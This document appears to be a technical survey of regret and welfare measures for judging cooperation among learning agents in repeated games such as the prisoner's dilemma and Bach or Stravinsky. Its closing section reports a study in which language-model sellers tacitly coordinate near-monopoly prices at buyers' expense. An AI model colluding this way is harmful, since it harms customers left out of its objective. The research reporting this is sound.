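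They also prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but not the reverse. In their example, the second player earns 1 whatever happens, so it has no regret of any kind. It plays c after the first player plays a, and d after the first player plays b. The first player earns 3/4 from a and 1 from b when the second plays c, and nothing when the second plays d. If the first player always plays a, it averages 3/4. If it switched permanently to b, the second player would respond with d and the first would earn nothing, so always playing a is a policy equilibrium. It is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because the first player would earn 1 from b if the second kept playing c.

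The same reasoning applies to two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout. Each earns 0.6 and would get 0.2 by switching to permanent defection, so their play is a policy equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is also a policy equilibrium. Moving from external to policy regret therefore allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but does not guarantee it.

### Comparing with strategies that react

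Most work on policy regret compares the agent with fixed actions, which seems narrow for a repeated game, since the agent could have played tit-for-tat itself or changed its approach halfway through. Liu and colleagues therefore define repeated policy regret, which compares the agent with sequences of strategies, one for each round, that can react to the history. It equals the average payoff the best such sequence would have earned minus the average payoff the agent's own strategies earn.

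The comparison holds the partner's strategy in each round fixed but lets its actions change. If the partner revises its strategy as it learns, the comparison uses the same revisions as in the actual match. Repeated policy regret therefore includes the partner's reactions under its current strategy, but not how it might have learned differently against a different opponent.

| Measure | Alternatives | Held fixed |
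|---|---|---|
| External regret | One action throughout | The partner's recorded actions |
| Policy regret | One action throughout | The partner's strategy |
| Disappointment | Any strategy on a chosen list | The partner's strategy |
| Repeated policy regret | Strategies that react and may change between rounds | The partner's strategy in each round |

Liu and colleagues limit how fast the alternatives may change and how much memory they may have, because otherwise no agent could be sure of a low score.

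Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, so each has an external regret of 0.4 a round. To find their repeated policy regret, we need the best possible reply to a tit-for-tat partner. Liu and colleagues consider an agent that cooperates with probability w in one round and w′ in the next. If the partner is about to cooperate, the agent's expected payoffs are:

- First round: 1 − 0.4w
- Second round: 0.2 + 0.8w − 0.2w′ − 0.2ww′
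- Total: 1.2 − 0.2w′ + w(0.4 − 0.2w′)

Since w′ is at most 1, the bracket in the last line is always positive, so the total is highest when w = 1, whatever the agent does in the second round. An agent that defects gains 0.4 at once, but in the next round it loses 0.6 if it goes back to cooperating and 0.8 if it defects again.

The argument applies to every round except the last, because the partner can't retaliate afterward. The best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 0.4 in total. This is 0.02 per round in a 20-round match and 0.0004 per round in a 1,000-round match. Mutual tit-for-tat therefore passes the test in long matches, even against the most flexible alternatives.

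### The Stag Hunt experiment

Liu and colleagues also tested whether learners that minimise a regret of this kind reach better outcomes. They used the Stag Hunt, in which each player chooses between a stag, which takes two hunters to catch, and a hare:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| Agent hunts hare | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. The stag equilibrium is better for both players, but hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above two thirds. Simple learners often fail to reach the stag equilibrium. If two players without memory each keep shifting probability towards the action with the higher current expected payoff, in proportion to the difference, they end up hunting stag only if their starting probabilities of hunting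 stag add up to more than 4/3. With random starting points, this happens in two cases out of nine.

The players in the experiment minimised a simplified score, local repeated policy regret. This score adds up the gains or losses from changing the agent's strategy in one round at a time, including the effect of the partner's reactions in later rounds. Liu and colleagues use it because the full version is hard to minimise. In the full version, the probabilities of successive actions multiply, so a learner that improves its strategy in small steps can get stuck.

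The experiment consisted of 10,000 runs, each with random starting strategies, 100,000 learning steps and a learning rate of 0.01. Players had memories of one, two or three rounds. The paper reports that minimising this regret led the players to the stag equilibrium more often, and concludes that it can encourage better outcomes. The evidence is limited to one small game, whose best outcome is already an equilibrium when only a single round is played. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners would have to discover a strategy like tit-for-tat, and the guarantees for the paper's learning methods don't cover such all-or-nothing reactions.

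### What the benchmark costs

A tester can compute external regret from a log of the match, but computing policy regret also requires knowing what the partner would have done if the agent had played differently.

The agent that defected in all 20 rounds would have the same log whether its partner was playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger, or a fixed schedule of one cooperation and 19 defections. Its policy regret is 7.2 if the partner was playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and 0 if the partner was following the fixed schedule.

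An agent can calculate its external regret during play and use it to choose its next action, as many learning algorithms do. It cannot do this with disappointment against an unknown partner, so Crandall treats disappointment as a measure for evaluating agents and leaves open how an algorithm could use it.

An evaluator who has the partner's program can test each alternative against a new copy of the partner. Running each of Crandall's twelve experts for the prisoner's dilemma through 50 matches of 1,000 rounds takes 600,000 rounds per partner, compared with 50,000 to measure the agent itself. Shorter trials can give the wrong answer. Crandall found that the best expert against S in Chicken after 100 rounds was not the best after 1,000, because S took a long time to accept what the expert that did better over 1,000 rounds was offering. If the list of alternatives is too long to test, the evaluator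 can instead train a best response to the partner, as some tests of team tasks do.

Fresh trials are harder to arrange with people because they remember earlier matches. The evaluator needs either other people who resemble the partner or a model of how the partner behaves. The model's predictions matter most for situations that the agent's own play never produced, and they may be least reliable there.

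Policy regret has a substitute that is easier to compute, which Crandall calls experienced regret and credits to de Farias and Megiddo. It compares the agent's average payoff with the average that its most successful expert earned in the rounds when the agent was following that expert. Computing it requires only a log, but it does not account for alternatives that the agent never tried. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has an experienced regret of zero because it has no record of what cooperation would have earned.

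Even agents that try all their experts can get a misleading score, because the partner's response to one expert may depend on which experts the agent used before. Against grim trigger, for example, cooperation looks worthless to an agent that has already defected. In Crandall's prisoner's dilemma matches against S, all the algorithms that choose among experts had low experienced regret after 50,000 rounds, although their average payoffs were very different.

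## Why no agent can be sure of low policy regret

An agent that uses multiplicative weights can be sure of low external regret with any partner, but no method gives the same guarantee for policy regret. To find out how a partner would react to different behaviour, the agent has to try it, and that can change how the partner behaves from then on.

### One wrong move

Loftin and Oliehoek illustrate the problem with a game in which the partner can play left, right or a safe third action. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

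| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the partner follows one of two grim-trigger strategies. One plays left until the agent plays right, then plays safe forever. The other plays right until the agent plays left, then plays safe forever. An agent that knew which strategy its partner followed would earn 2 a round.

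An agent that doesn't know which partner it has will make a first move that is wrong for one of the two. If it plays left first with probability p, its long-run average is at most 1 + p against the left-playing partner and 2 − p against the right-playing one. The lower of these bounds is highest when p is one half, where both equal 1.5. Every agent therefore has a policy regret of at least 0.5 a round against at least one of the partners, however well it learns afterwards.

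The odds can be much worse. De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, describe a partner in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The partner has a secret sequence of, say, 20 choices and plays at random for the first 20 rounds. If the agent's choices follow the sequence, the partner shows tails forever, so the agent can win every round. Otherwise the partner keeps playing at random, and the agent averages zero. There are about a million possible sequences, and the agent gets no clue to the right one during the first 20 rounds.

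### Partners that an agent can test

De Farias and Megiddo conclude that the agent needs some assumption about its partner, and they propose flexibility. A partner is flexible with respect to a list of experts if each expert e has a fixed value μₑ such that, after any history, the average payoff from following e for the next s rounds differs from μₑ by an expected amount of at most c/sʳ. The constants c and r must be the same for all histories, with r greater than 1/4.

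Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to the two fixed actions in the prisoner's dilemma. After the first round, steady cooperation earns 0.6 a round and steady defection earns 0.2, whatever happened before, so the average over s rounds is within 0.8/s of its long-run value. Grim trigger is not flexible, because steady cooperation earns 0.6 a round if the agent has never defected and nothing if it has.

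De Farias and Megiddo designed their strategic experts algorithm for flexible partners. It divides the match into phases and follows one expert in each:

1. In phase i, pick an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise, pick the expert with the best average payoff so far.
2. If this is the nth time the agent has picked this expert, follow it for n rounds.
3. Update the expert's average, counting only rounds in which the agent followed it, and start the next phase.

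The phases have to get longer because short trials are misleading. Against tit-for-tat, a one-round trial of defection can earn 1, while a one-round trial of cooperation earns at most 0.6. In a ten-round trial, defection averages at most 0.28 a round and cooperation at least 0.54.

The agent never stops trying experts at random, but these trials take up a shrinking share of the phases. De Farias and Megiddo prove that, against a flexible partner, the agent's long-run average is at least the highest μₑ with probability one. They do not say how long the average takes to reach that level. If one of the experts plays a safe strategy, the algorithm also secures that strategy's guaranteed payoff against any partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, always defecting guarantees 0.2.

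### Partners that take ever longer to respond

Many learning algorithms are not flexible, because they give old rounds as much weight as recent ones. Suppose the partner in the left-right game has the same payoffs as the agent and uses fictitious play. If the agent plays left for 100 rounds and then switches to right, the partner keeps playing left for another 100 rounds, during which the agent earns nothing. Soon afterwards, the agent earns 2 a round. If it had played left for 10,000 rounds, the wait would be 10,000 rounds, so no fixed trial length is always enough to reveal the benefit of switching.

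Loftin and Oliehoek note that an algorithm called follow or explore can handle waits that grow during the match, but only if they grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played, which is 10 after 10,000 rounds.

They therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if each expert has a value μₑ that the agent will average in the long run by following that expert forever, whatever happened before. The condition does not limit how long the partner takes to adapt. Every flexible partner is open-ended, but grim trigger is not. A partner that uses fictitious play is open-ended if both players have the same payoffs and the experts are fixed actions.

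### A partner that defeats each learner

An open-ended partner always forgives in the end, so no mistake can cost the agent its chance of a good result. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that this is still not enough. They use a coordination game with N actions, in which the agent earns 1 for matching its partner and 0 otherwise, and compare the agent with the N fixed actions. If N is at least 3, then for any learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner that causes a long-run regret per round of

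Policy regret ≥ ½ ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

The partner's designer can choose any positive δ, however small. When δ is close to zero, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions, 0.32 for ten and 0.48 for a hundred. The designer knows the learner's algorithm and tailors the partner to it.

If the learner eventually settles on one action, the designer makes the partner play at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. Every action averages 1/N against random play, so the learner has no evidence to guide its choice. At least one of the N actions has a probability of at most 1/N of being the one it settles on. After the random phase, the partner plays this neglected action whenever the learner has just played it, and otherwise continues at random. A learner that settled on the neglected action would earn 1 a round, but one that settled on any other action keeps earning 1/N because it never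 tries the neglected one. The learner's expected average reward is therefore at most about 2/N, so its policy regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ, or nearly 0.8 with ten actions.

The strategic experts algorithm would beat this partner, because it never stops exploring and would eventually try the neglected action for long enough. Against learners that keep exploring, the designer uses a different partner. Each time the learner switches actions, this partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with the new one. It plays at random for that long and starts matching only if the learner is still playing the new action. The designer allows a smaller chance of error with each switch, so that the chances add up to at most δ.

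The learner will therefore probably see only random play and average about 1/N a round, although it could have earned 1 a round in the long run by staying with any one action. Its policy regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ, or nearly 0.9 with ten actions. Longer trials don't help, because the partner's waits grow with them.

A learner can also choose at random whether it ever settles. Let γ be the probability that it never does, and let x = (N − 2)/N − δ. The partner for learners that settle causes a regret of at least x − γ, and the partner for learners that explore causes at least γx. The designer chooses the partner with the larger bound. The learner minimizes that larger bound by setting γ = x/(1 + x), which makes both bounds equal to x²/(1 + x). Because x is less than 1, this is more than x²/2, the bound in the theorem. With ten actions, x²/(1 + x) is about 0.36.

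These partners are strange because, if they had the same payoffs as the agent, they would lose most of their own payoff by playing at random. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest that future work should assume that partners adapt rationally. Under one version of this assumption, a partner reacts to the agent only if it expects to gain by doing so. For example, a partner that is certain the agent will play left has no reason to prepare a punishment for playing right.

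It is also unclear whether a computer program could always act as the partner. If the learner is certain to keep exploring, a program can simulate it further and further ahead until a switch is likely enough. If the learner might stop exploring, a switch may never become likely enough, and the simulation could run forever. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable learner could avoid policy regret against all computable open-ended partners, and no answer seems to have appeared since.

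### A score that ignores early mistakes

An evaluator can change the score instead of restricting the partner. Loftin and Oliehoek define open-ended regret, which has a lower benchmark. The benchmark is the long-run average reward that the best expert could still guarantee if an adversary had chosen the agent's actions for any finite number of opening rounds.

Against either grim-trigger partner in the left-right game, the adversary would set off the punishment, after which both actions earn 1. The benchmark is therefore 1 instead of 2, and an agent that guessed wrong has no open-ended regret. But an agent that defects from the start against grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma also has no open-ended regret, because the benchmark there falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

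The theorem still applies to open-ended regret. With an open-ended partner, the opening rounds don't affect what an expert earns in the long run, so the adversary can't lower the benchmark. Open-ended regret then equals policy regret, and the same bound holds. The learners in the proof fail because they never discover a good result that remains available throughout, so they fail even when their early mistakes don't count.

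### When low policy regret is achievable

Liu and colleagues examine what an agent needs for low repeated policy regret, which compares the agent with strategies that can react and change during the match. They first show that these strategies must not change too fast. Otherwise they would include one that plays the best action for each round separately, and no agent can be sure of coming close to that.

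The alternatives must not have perfect memory either, because a single fixed strategy that counts the rounds could contain the whole sequence of best actions.

The partner's memory also has to be imperfect, and limiting its length is not enough. Liu and colleagues construct a partner that remembers only the previous round. In round 2, it copies or reverses the agent's first action, depending on its own opening move. After that, it repeats its own previous action forever, so the agent's first action affects the whole match. The partner chooses the opening that is worse for the agent, given how likely the agent is to play each first action. The agent then faces permanent defection with probability at least 1/2. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent's regret stays at about 1/8 a round or more.

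Liu and colleagues therefore assume that memory fades, in a sense that excludes tit-for-tat. If the last k rounds are held fixed, changing earlier rounds can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/(1 − γᵏ⁺¹), where γ is now a constant below 1 that measures how slowly memory fades. If γ is 0.5, changing what happened before the last three rounds can raise a probability by at most about 7%.

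With fading memory on both sides, total regret grows no faster than about T^0.8 × P^0.2, where P is the total change allowed in the alternatives. This result assumes a routine that can solve a hard optimisation problem almost exactly. Without that routine, Liu and colleagues also need the partner to change slowly and every player to keep some randomness in its choices. Reducing average regret to ε then takes about Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ is the total change in the partner's strategies and the alternatives. For an ε of 0.1, this is 10,000 times Δ, not counting constant factors that grow exponentially with the length of memory. After each round, both methods also use the partner's full strategy for that round, which an agent that sees only actions doesn't have.

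Similar limits apply in Markov games, whose state changes as the players act. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, the learner chooses a policy for each episode, and the partner reacts to the learner's policies. If partners can remember all of those policies, some partner will cause regret in proportion to the number of episodes. A short memory and a fixed rule for reacting still don't ensure low regret, because the partner may react quite differently to two nearly identical policies. The learner may then have to try almost every policy. With two actions, five states and five steps per episode, there are 2²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 34 million.

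The paper therefore adds the assumption that the partner's reaction in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do there. It calls such partners "consistent", a term unrelated to Hannan consistency. If a consistent partner reacts only to the current policy, the learner in this example has 50 reactions to learn instead of 34 million, and its regret grows with √T.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves a √T rate for policy regret, up to logarithmic factors, in games where the players see only part of the state. The proof assumes that the partner reacts only to the learner's last m policies and that its reaction varies smoothly with them. After each change of policy, the learner has to wait m − 1 episodes until the partner is reacting only to the new one, so the algorithm changes policy rarely. With each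 change, it doubles the maximum time it may keep a policy, and it drops a policy early only if the results contradict the model behind it. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on √T in general, even if the partner always takes the same action, because the learner still has to find out which of its own options is best.

| Result | Main limits on the partner | Growth of total regret | Play needed to halve the average |
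|---|---|---|---|
| De Farias and Megiddo | Flexible | Slower than T | No rate given |
| Liu and colleagues, with the optimisation routine | Fading memory | About T^0.8 | 32 times as much |
| Liu and colleagues, without it | Limited memory, some randomness, slow change | About T^0.75 | 16 times as much |
| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Limited memory, unchanging and separate reactions in each state | About √T | 4 times as much |
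| Arora | Limited memory, smooth reactions | About √T | 4 times as much |

Liu and colleagues' figures assume that the total change in strategies stays constant as the match gets longer. The rates are slower partly because Liu and colleagues compare the agent with alternatives that can change during play, whereas the Markov game results are relative to one fixed policy.

### Reading a high score

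An evaluator can't expect every good agent to reach zero policy regret. In the left-right game, every agent's regret averages at least 0.5 over the two grim-trigger partners, so an agent that averages 0.5 has done as well as possible.

A match can also be too short for the agent to recover from its early choices. Suppose that matching on A earns 2, matching on B earns 1, and the agent and a partner using fictitious play have both played B for 100 rounds. If the agent switches to A, the partner stays with B for 50 rounds, picks at random in the next and then plays A. The agent earns nothing for 50 rounds, 1 on average in the next and 2 a round from then on, so switching earns more than staying only if more than 101 rounds remain. In a 200-round match only 100 remain, so the agent is right to stay with B. It still ends up with a policy regret of about 1 a round, because always playing A would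 have earned nearly twice as much.

Extending the match can help distinguish these cases. The agent's regret against fictitious play will shrink if it uses the extra time to switch to A, but its regret against a triggered grim-trigger partner will not. An evaluator who has the partner's program can also start it from several histories and check whether the same expert eventually earns the same payoff from each. If the payoffs differ, some of the regret may come from a mistake that the agent could neither foresee nor undo.

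The agent may need less time with a new partner if it has already studied records of how similar partners play. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (2024) explores this approach.

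## Welfare scores: adding, multiplying or equalising payoffs

An agent that always defects against an unconditional cooperator has no external or policy regret, although its partner gets nothing. Welfare functions also count the partner's payoff, but different functions can rank the same two results differently.

### Four ways to combine two payoffs

Let v₁ and v₂ be the players' average payoffs per round, and let d₁ and d₂ be their fallbacks, meaning what each gets if cooperation fails. Four rules are common:

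- The sum, or utilitarian welfare, is v₁ + v₂.
- The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over their fallbacks: (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂).
- The minimum, or egalitarian welfare, is the smaller of the two gains.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the largest gain each player could have had without pushing the other below its fallback. It selects the Pareto-optimal result that gives both players the same fraction of that largest gain. An evaluator can rate any other result by the smaller of the two fractions.

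The next table applies the first three to the prisoner's dilemma, with both fallbacks set to zero.

| Result | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Players take turns exploiting each other | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A cooperator faces a defector | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

All three scores rank mutual cooperation first, but they differ on exploitation. The sum rates a match in which one player exploits the other throughout much higher than mutual defection, because the defector gains 0.8 and the cooperator loses only 0.2. It rates such a match exactly as high as taking turns. The product and the minimum both rank constant exploitation last in the table.

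The product has to use each player's average payoff across rounds. When the players take turns, one of them gets nothing in each round, so the product for any single round is zero.

In games where the players want different things, the rules can also pick out different results as best. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together, and both get nothing if they choose different concerts. Bach gives the agent 4 and the partner 1, while Stravinsky gives them 2 each.

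| Result | Payoffs | Sum | Product | Minimum | Smaller fraction of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Alternating | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The sum of the payoffs is highest when both players choose Bach, and the minimum payoff is highest when both choose Stravinsky. The product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select alternating between the two, which gives each player three quarters of the most it could get.

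### Choosing the fallback

Whether exploitation scores higher than mutual defection under the product depends on the fallbacks. Adding 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma does not change what either player should do. But if the fallbacks stay at zero, the product becomes 2.56 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a cooperator facing a defector and 1.44 for mutual defection, so exploitation now scores higher than mutual defection under the product as well.

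Mutual defection is a more natural fallback for this game, and Stastny and colleagues also treat it as the failure of cooperation. With the original payoffs and fallbacks of 0.2, the product of gains is 0.16 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −0.16 for exploitation. Adding a constant to the payoffs doesn't change these products, because it raises the fallbacks by the same amount. The evaluator must exclude results that leave both players below their fallbacks, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

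### Can one player's payoffs be compared with the other's?

Adding payoffs makes sense only if a point is worth as much to one player as to the other. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the partner's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by ten, perhaps because the partner's designer used a different scale. The payoffs then sum to 6.6 when both players cooperate and to 10 when the partner exploits the agent, so the agent maximises the sum by letting the partner exploit it in every round.

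In Bach or Stravinsky, the same change reverses which outcome the sum and the minimum each favour. Bach now gives the agent 4 and the partner 10, while Stravinsky gives them 2 and 20, so the sum favours Stravinsky and the minimum favours Bach. The product becomes ten times as high for every outcome, so its ranking stays the same, provided the evaluator also multiplies the partner's fallback by ten. Leaving the fallback unchanged has the same effect as cutting it to a tenth under the original payoffs. The change doesn't affect the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule either, because that rule uses only fractions.

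Many economists reject comparisons of this kind between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them and points out that questions of equality and distribution require them. He proposes using the smallest noticeable increase in happiness as a common unit. Artificial agents have no obvious equivalent. Their payoffs are numbers that a designer chose, so the evaluator has to decide what a point is worth before adding payoffs together.

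### The case for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for using the sum in the 1950s. In one, an impartial observer has an equal chance of being either player, and so would want the highest average payoff, which is half the sum. This explains why the sum ranks exploitation above mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. An even chance of getting 0 or 1 is worth 0.5 to the observer, while mutual defection gives 0.2 for certain.

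Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual payoffs if two assumptions hold. The first is that each person, and society as a whole, judges a gamble by the average value of its possible results. The second is that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is.

The product violates the first assumption. In Bach or Stravinsky, both concerts score 4 but a coin toss between them scores 4.5, so the toss counts as better than either of its possible results. Defenders of the product can reply that a toss is fairer because it gives both players a chance of their favourite. They can also point out that in a repeated game, alternating between the concerts gives both players their average payoffs without a gamble.

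Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Giving both players equal weight requires comparing their payoffs, which is awkward because each player's payoffs can be rescaled. Amartya Sen raised a further objection that the theorem's payoffs describe people's choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are.

### The case for multiplying

The product comes from the theory of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled bargainers should each expect to gain. He set the result of not cooperating to zero for both and treated the scale of each player's payoffs as arbitrary. A solution should then meet four conditions, or axioms:

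- No other available result is better for both players.
- If the situation is symmetric, the players gain equally.
- Changing the scale of one player's payoffs does not change which result is chosen.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen does not change the result either.

Only the product satisfies all four, provided that the players can mix results by randomising or, in a repeated game, by alternating. The proof is short:

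1. Find the result with the highest product, and rescale both players' payoffs so that this result becomes (1, 1).
2. No available result can now have a sum above 2. If one did, mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1.
3. All the available results therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no sum exceeds 2. In that larger set, the first two axioms select (1, 1).
4. Removing the added options does not change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

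In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine goods. In the solution, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill but only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the sum of the gains would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. Maximising the product therefore makes the total slightly smaller here, but gives more to the player who gains less.

However, multiplying payoffs does not always favour the weaker side. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating its tariff t, between 0 and 1, on the Union's goods. If the payoffs are t for the country and 1 − t for the Union, the product is highest at a tariff of 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with a payoff of √t, the tariff that maximises the product falls to 1/3.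 The country gets a worse deal because it is more afraid of getting no deal. This may be a realistic prediction about bargaining, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness.

The axiom about removed options is also controversial, because an option that nobody chooses may still affect what a player can reasonably demand. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule would set the risk-averse country's tariff at about 0.38.

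| Property | Sum | Product | Minimum | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both players alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by rescaling one player's payoffs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unaffected by removing unchosen options | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Improving an option never hurts either player | No | No | Yes | Only in some cases |

The table follows Stastny and colleagues except in its last entry, where they put an unqualified yes. The property in that entry holds when neither player's largest possible gain changes, but it can fail otherwise. If Bach paid the agent 8 instead of 4, the agent's largest possible gain would double, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would lower the partner's payoff from 1.5 to 1.4.

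All four rules can select a Pareto-optimal result, although the minimum needs a tie-break when several results give the worse-off player the same amount. Pareto-optimality alone is a weak requirement, because it only rules out results where both players could have done better. Baumann recommends it as a goal for learning agents for this reason. He applies it to equilibria, which rules out the outcome where one player cooperates and the other defects.

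### The gap to the best attainable welfare

A welfare of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what the game allows. The raw welfare gap is the best attainable welfare minus the welfare reached. For mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the gap is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 per round when welfare is the sum of payoffs.

Dividing by the best attainable welfare gives a normalised gap of 67%, but this figure depends on where the payoff scale starts. It would fall to 25% if every payoff were 1 higher. Dividing by the difference between the best welfare and the welfare at the fallback is safer, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the result. If the fallback is mutual defection, the gap is 100% for mutual defection and 25% for a cooperator facing a defector.

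Some papers call the total raw gap over a match "regret", although it does not depend on one agent's best reply. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) uses the highest welfare in any equilibrium of the stage game as its benchmark. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 0.4, so two cooperators would have a gap of −0.8. The paper also allows approximate equilibria, in which players tolerate a small loss from not switching. Mutual cooperation counts as one if each player tolerates a loss of 0.4.

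The product is measured by adding up the logarithms of the payoffs in each round. By this method, alternating between Bach and Stravinsky scores no higher than always choosing Bach, because the product of the payoffs is 4 in every round. Alternating scores higher only if each player's payoffs are averaged across rounds before being multiplied.

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, use as a benchmark the highest weighted sum of payoffs among results that leave every agent above a minimum payoff. They also show how agents can reach it without knowing each other's payoffs. The agents first act at random, and after each round an agent with payoff u broadcasts its approval with probability ε^(1−u), where ε is a small number. With n agents, the chance that all of them approve is ε^(n−W), where W is the sum of their payoffs, so results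 with a higher sum get unanimous approval more often. Each agent then settles on the action it played most often in the rounds that everyone approved.

With an ε of 0.01, two players would both approve of mutual cooperation about 2.5% of the time and of mutual defection about 0.06%. The total gap grows only with the logarithm of the match length. In a simulated game with ten agents, an older method without communication was still about 11% below the best welfare after ten billion steps. The new method's guarantee depends on every agent following the protocol, so it does not cover an unknown partner.

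### Reasonable agents that fail together

Two designers may both train agents to maximise welfare but choose different welfare functions. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent trained on the sum goes to Bach every time, and a partner trained on the minimum goes to Stravinsky. Both get nothing, although each would have done better if they had both been trained on the same function, whichever of the two it was.

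Stastny and colleagues tested this with cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately. Their agents learn a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function, and they punish a partner that seems to depart from that policy. One welfare function was the sum of the payoffs, and the other was the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

The harder of the two bargaining games is played on a grid with coins. The players can pick up a "cooperation" coin only together, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more than the other. Each player can also pick up "disagreement" coins of its own colour. An agent that cares about inequality will want the disadvantaged player to take some of these without being punished.

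Any single welfare function would have favoured one side of the dispute, so Stastny and colleagues scored each result with whichever of the two functions gave it the higher score. A score of 1 means the best possible result under that function, and 0 means a complete breakdown in which nobody receives anything.

| First player maximises | Second player: sum | Second player: sum with inequality penalty | Second player: flexible |
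|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same welfare function did well. Agents with different functions scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, so disagreement did not always cause failure. The result probably depends on which player wants more equality. A disadvantaged player that wants more equality would take extra coins, which its partner would mistake for defection, whereas an advantaged player that wants more equality would offer a concession its partner does not insist on. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners that were only following a different welfare function.

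The flexible agents accept both functions and choose again when they notice that their partner is following the other one. Making just one player flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player it was. But a flexible agent ends up adopting the function of any partner that refuses to switch, so such a partner can exploit it.

Agents can run into this problem even if nobody gives them a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its own behaviour changes what the other learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated with each other. In Bach or Stravinsky, different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. All these games were small, and the agents that punish fully knew each other's rewards. Agents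 that have to guess what their partner wants would probably find it harder to tell a partner with a different idea of fairness from one that is defecting.

### Whose payoffs count

A welfare function covers only the parties that the evaluator includes, usually the players. Price competition, for example, resembles a prisoner's dilemma for sellers, because they all earn more if they keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the others. If the sellers cooperate, their customers pay higher prices, and a welfare function that includes only the sellers leaves out that loss.

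In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices in a simulated market with four sellers. Lee instructed each model to maximise its own long-run profit, and the models could not communicate. In each period they received recent prices and their own sales and profits. Lee used small models from four providers and ran each combination of sellers 20 times for 200 periods.

If all four sellers charge the competitive price of 1.33, their joint profit is about 0.33 and the buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, is 1.02. At the monopoly price of 2.05, joint profit rises to 0.80 but the buyers' surplus falls to 0.36, so the combined total for sellers and buyers falls from about 1.35 to 1.16.

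In the next table, a profit index of 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. For the other two indices, 0 means monopoly and 1 means competition.

| Sellers | Profit index | Buyers' index | Index for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| One each of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 | −3.42 |

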